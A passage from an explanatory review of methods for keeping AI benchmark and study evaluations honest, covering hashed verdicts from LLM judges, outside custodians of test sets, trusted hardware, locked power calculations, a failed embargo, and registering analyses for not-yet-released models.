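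Hashes can also commit a judge to a verdict before the judge learns whose work it is. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) notes that an operator can claim to have run a test blind when nobody can verify it. In its proposed system, language models acting as judges submit hashes of their opinions to a blockchain, and only then learn which model they have judged. If a judge hashed only the word "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched, so the judge would have to add random text before hashing. The hash would still not show whether the judge had recognised the model by its style.

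### Putting the test in someone else's hands

Researchers cannot run the test early if an outside party holds the test materials. In *DEP* (2026), a protocol for running benchmarks over a network, the correct answers and scoring code stay on the benchmark's server. The tester sends in outputs and receives scores. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an occasional exam in which even the types of problem stay secret. Participants would submit their models before seeing any problems, one organiser would run every model in the same way, and the problems and code would become public afterwards.

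In the example, a colleague outside the team's project could hold the 1,200 tasks and their checker until the registry has dated the plan. The colleague should also refuse trial submissions, because the developers would learn something about the test from every score they got back.

In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol for auditing claims by AI research agents. An independent authority approves the question, holds the sealed test and dates the records before anything runs. Every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for false positives, so a researcher can't abandon a disappointing run and start again with the full allowance. Their own demonstrations lacked this protection because they ran the audits locally and no authority certified them.

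Hardware can do part of the custodian's work. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running benchmarks in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that keeps its contents private and can produce a signed record of what ran there. The record links a score to a particular model, dataset and program. It would show that the scored run was also the first only if the tasks could not be read outside the environment and a public list included every run. Running the model in the prototype cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics processor.

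### A locked power calculation

Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, tested software that checks from video whether a surgeon removing a gallbladder has exposed the anatomy well enough to proceed. They expected that, with its threshold set in the usual way, the software would wrongly confirm more than 10% of disputed videos, in which one of three experts had judged the view sufficient but the panel had ruled it insufficient.

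The researchers hashed 34 files, including the protocol, code, models, thresholds and power calculation. They then scored the 300 test videos, saved the scores and logged their hash before downloading any test labels. They evaluated the test set once and recorded every later analysis of its labels in an access log.

The sequence is careful, but readers have to trust that it was followed. No third party dated the lock, and Xiang and colleagues will release the lock file and log only on publication. A download record from the organisation that hosts the labels would be better evidence.

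The power calculation was among the locked files, so the researchers could not adjust it to suit the result. It gave 68% power with an expected 58 disputed videos. That power corresponds to a true error rate of about 21%, the rate in their development data. The test set contained only 39 disputed videos, which reduces the power to about 57%. The software wrongly confirmed eight of them (p = 0.037). With seven, the result would not have been significant, so the evidence is weaker than the word "confirmed" suggests. If a custodian had counted the disputed videos beforehand and reported only the total, the researchers could have looked for more before the test.

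Logs like theirs can cover more than the test labels. A participant in the study behind *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) suggested logging and time-stamping what researchers do while preparing data and training models. If an evaluation uses a commercial model, the provider's usage records would be a useful check because the team can't edit them.

### New items for every round

Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HydroJEV*, developed a system that decides whether an alarm in a water network comes from a cyberattack, a physical fault, normal operation or a faulty sensor. In each round of testing, they hashed the question, the code and the analysis script before generating the simulated test cases. The script analysed each set of cases once and would not overwrite its output. After that, they used the set only as development data.

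Two designs looked successful on the earlier sets, but only one succeeded on the fresh sets. The first design combined a fast model with hand-written rules. On four earlier sets, it beat the rules by an average of 0.047 and the fast model by 0.049, on an accuracy score from 0 to 1. On two fresh sets, the differences were −0.001 and −0.035. The second design used the fast model to settle some cases and sent the rest to a slower language model. On the same fresh sets, its score was within the registered margin of 0.03 below the slower model's, and the fast model settled 35% to 38% of the cases.

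Mu and colleagues also kept to their plan when it made a test fail. They had registered eight tests for the fifth round but excluded the data for four of them. One of the remaining tests gave p = 0.0117, which would have passed under a correction for four tests. They kept the correction for eight, which set the threshold at 0.0083, and reported the test as not met.

Under this procedure, anyone with the simulator could have generated the fourth-round cases early, because the researchers had reserved the seeds in advance and the same seed always produces the same cases. Digits from a public lottery drawn after registration would make a better seed, because nobody could know them beforehand or keep redrawing them. The team in the example can't generate its tasks by program, but it could pay experts to write them after it registers.

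### An embargo that failed

In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, Marincat (2026) trained 60 small systems that each use a language model in four linked steps to work through arithmetic. He tested whether the systems handle new combinations of operations better when each step can read only its own instructions. Marincat hashed 38 files, and Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, stored a copy before he drew the seed for the test. A script was to compute the verdict once, with a lock file to block a second run.

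The plan also prohibited evaluating any system on the main test before all 60 had finished training. But the software evaluated each system as soon as it was ready, so 59 of the 60 evaluations were too early. Marincat had therefore seen summaries of the results when he corrected the expected number of test cases for a secondary check from 1,224 to 2,448. He made the correction 33 seconds before the verdict script started. It was needed because the original number was based on two sets of wordings instead of four.

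The most serious risk was that Marincat would use early results to decide how many systems to train or which to rerun. He reports no such decisions. The number of systems was already fixed, and he says he repeated runs only after logged equipment failures. All 12 planned pairs passed the main comparison, and the smallest advantage was 0.39 against a required 0.20. Selective reruns are unlikely to explain a result that consistent, although a result close to the threshold would have deserved much less trust. Readers can't verify everything, because some records are missing, including those of the checks on the rented computers.

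The disclosure is useful because it gives the number of early evaluations and the order of events. Marincat had also reported an earlier study as a failure because its median accuracy was 0.6988, just below the registered minimum of 0.70. This openness makes his account more believable, but it can't replace the missing records. A better safeguard would have been to encrypt the test data and release the key after the last training run.

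### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a different solution, which works even if the test items are public. The researcher

1. develops the procedure on current models;
2. registers the complete analysis, along with a rule for which future models are eligible;
3. waits for the first eligible model to be released;
4. runs the registered analysis on that model.

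Nobody can tune a prompt on a model that does not exist yet, but someone with early access could tune one on a model that has not been released. The rule for which models are eligible has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It can name model families and set limits on price, benchmark scores or the share of unusable outputs. It should also state what happens if a model fails those checks or a new family appears.

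To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues used two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and the researchers presumed that none were. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day had fewer about half the time. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs.

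The researchers tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies, varying the prompt, the randomness setting and the number of items per request. The manipulation failed on the next usable model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%, interval 54% to 88%) and in 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%, interval 58% to 84%). At least 60% of manipulations still failed when they simulated someone choosing the most promising configuration.

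They also followed their own protocol. They registered on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Someone registering on a random day during the study period would have waited an average of 14.5 days for an eligible model, with a median of 10.3. Of the seven configurations that had succeeded on the previous model, six failed on Grok 4.20.

### How strong that evidence is

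The thresholds make these figures hard to interpret. With 100 diary pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 53% about 31% of the time. A significant result in a one-sided test requires 59%. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, but many of the "manipulations" found with it may be due to chance.

The published results support that suspicion. In the diary task, 27% of successful manipulations carried over to the next model, but 24% of all usable results crossed the threshold. A configuration that had worked once was hardly more likely than any other to work again. In the review task, the figures were 26% and 12%, so some configurations did have a lasting effect. Four of the six that carried over gave the model ten reviews at a time.

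The protocol therefore seems to remove most of the advantage of searching for a favourable configuration, as intended. It is less clear how well the protocol would stop a prompt that reliably biases many models. Only two diary results reached 59%, both with the same model. Neither carried over, but two cases are far too few to establish a rate. The 44 cases also share the same 100 pairs and overlapping models, so the interval around 73% is probably too narrow. The prospective result is based on seven configurations and one new model.

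More items would have helped. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53% with 80% power in a one-sided test takes about 1,700 pairs, and the full diary dataset had 9,161.

Waiting for a new model without registering would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that crossed a threshold, so a researcher who hadn't registered a configuration could still have searched for one that did. If the team registers A and B for the next model, it will learn which configuration works better with that model. That is useful if the team plans to upgrade anyway, but it can't settle which configuration to use with the current model.

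### Choosing a sample size for an unknown model

The registration template from Thomas and colleagues includes a field for the number of items but not for the variance used to calculate it. Since the model doesn't exist at registration, nobody can know then how often A and B will disagree when they use it. This is an inference from the protocol, and Thomas and colleagues do not discuss it. The team's disagreement rate of 0.31 comes from the current model, and a new one could raise or lower it.

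The team could set a cautious bound by running A and B with several current models on the validation tasks and planning for the highest discordance rate. If the rates ranged from 0.22 to 0.36, it would register 1,123 tasks. With 966 tasks and a true rate of 0.36, the power would be about 74%. The next model's rate could still exceed 0.36, so the plan should also state the minimum detectable effect at a higher rate.

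The other option is to register the blinded internal pilot described earlier, with the same minimum of 966 tasks and maximum of 1,200. The first 483 tasks would then measure how often A and B disagree when they use the new model itself.
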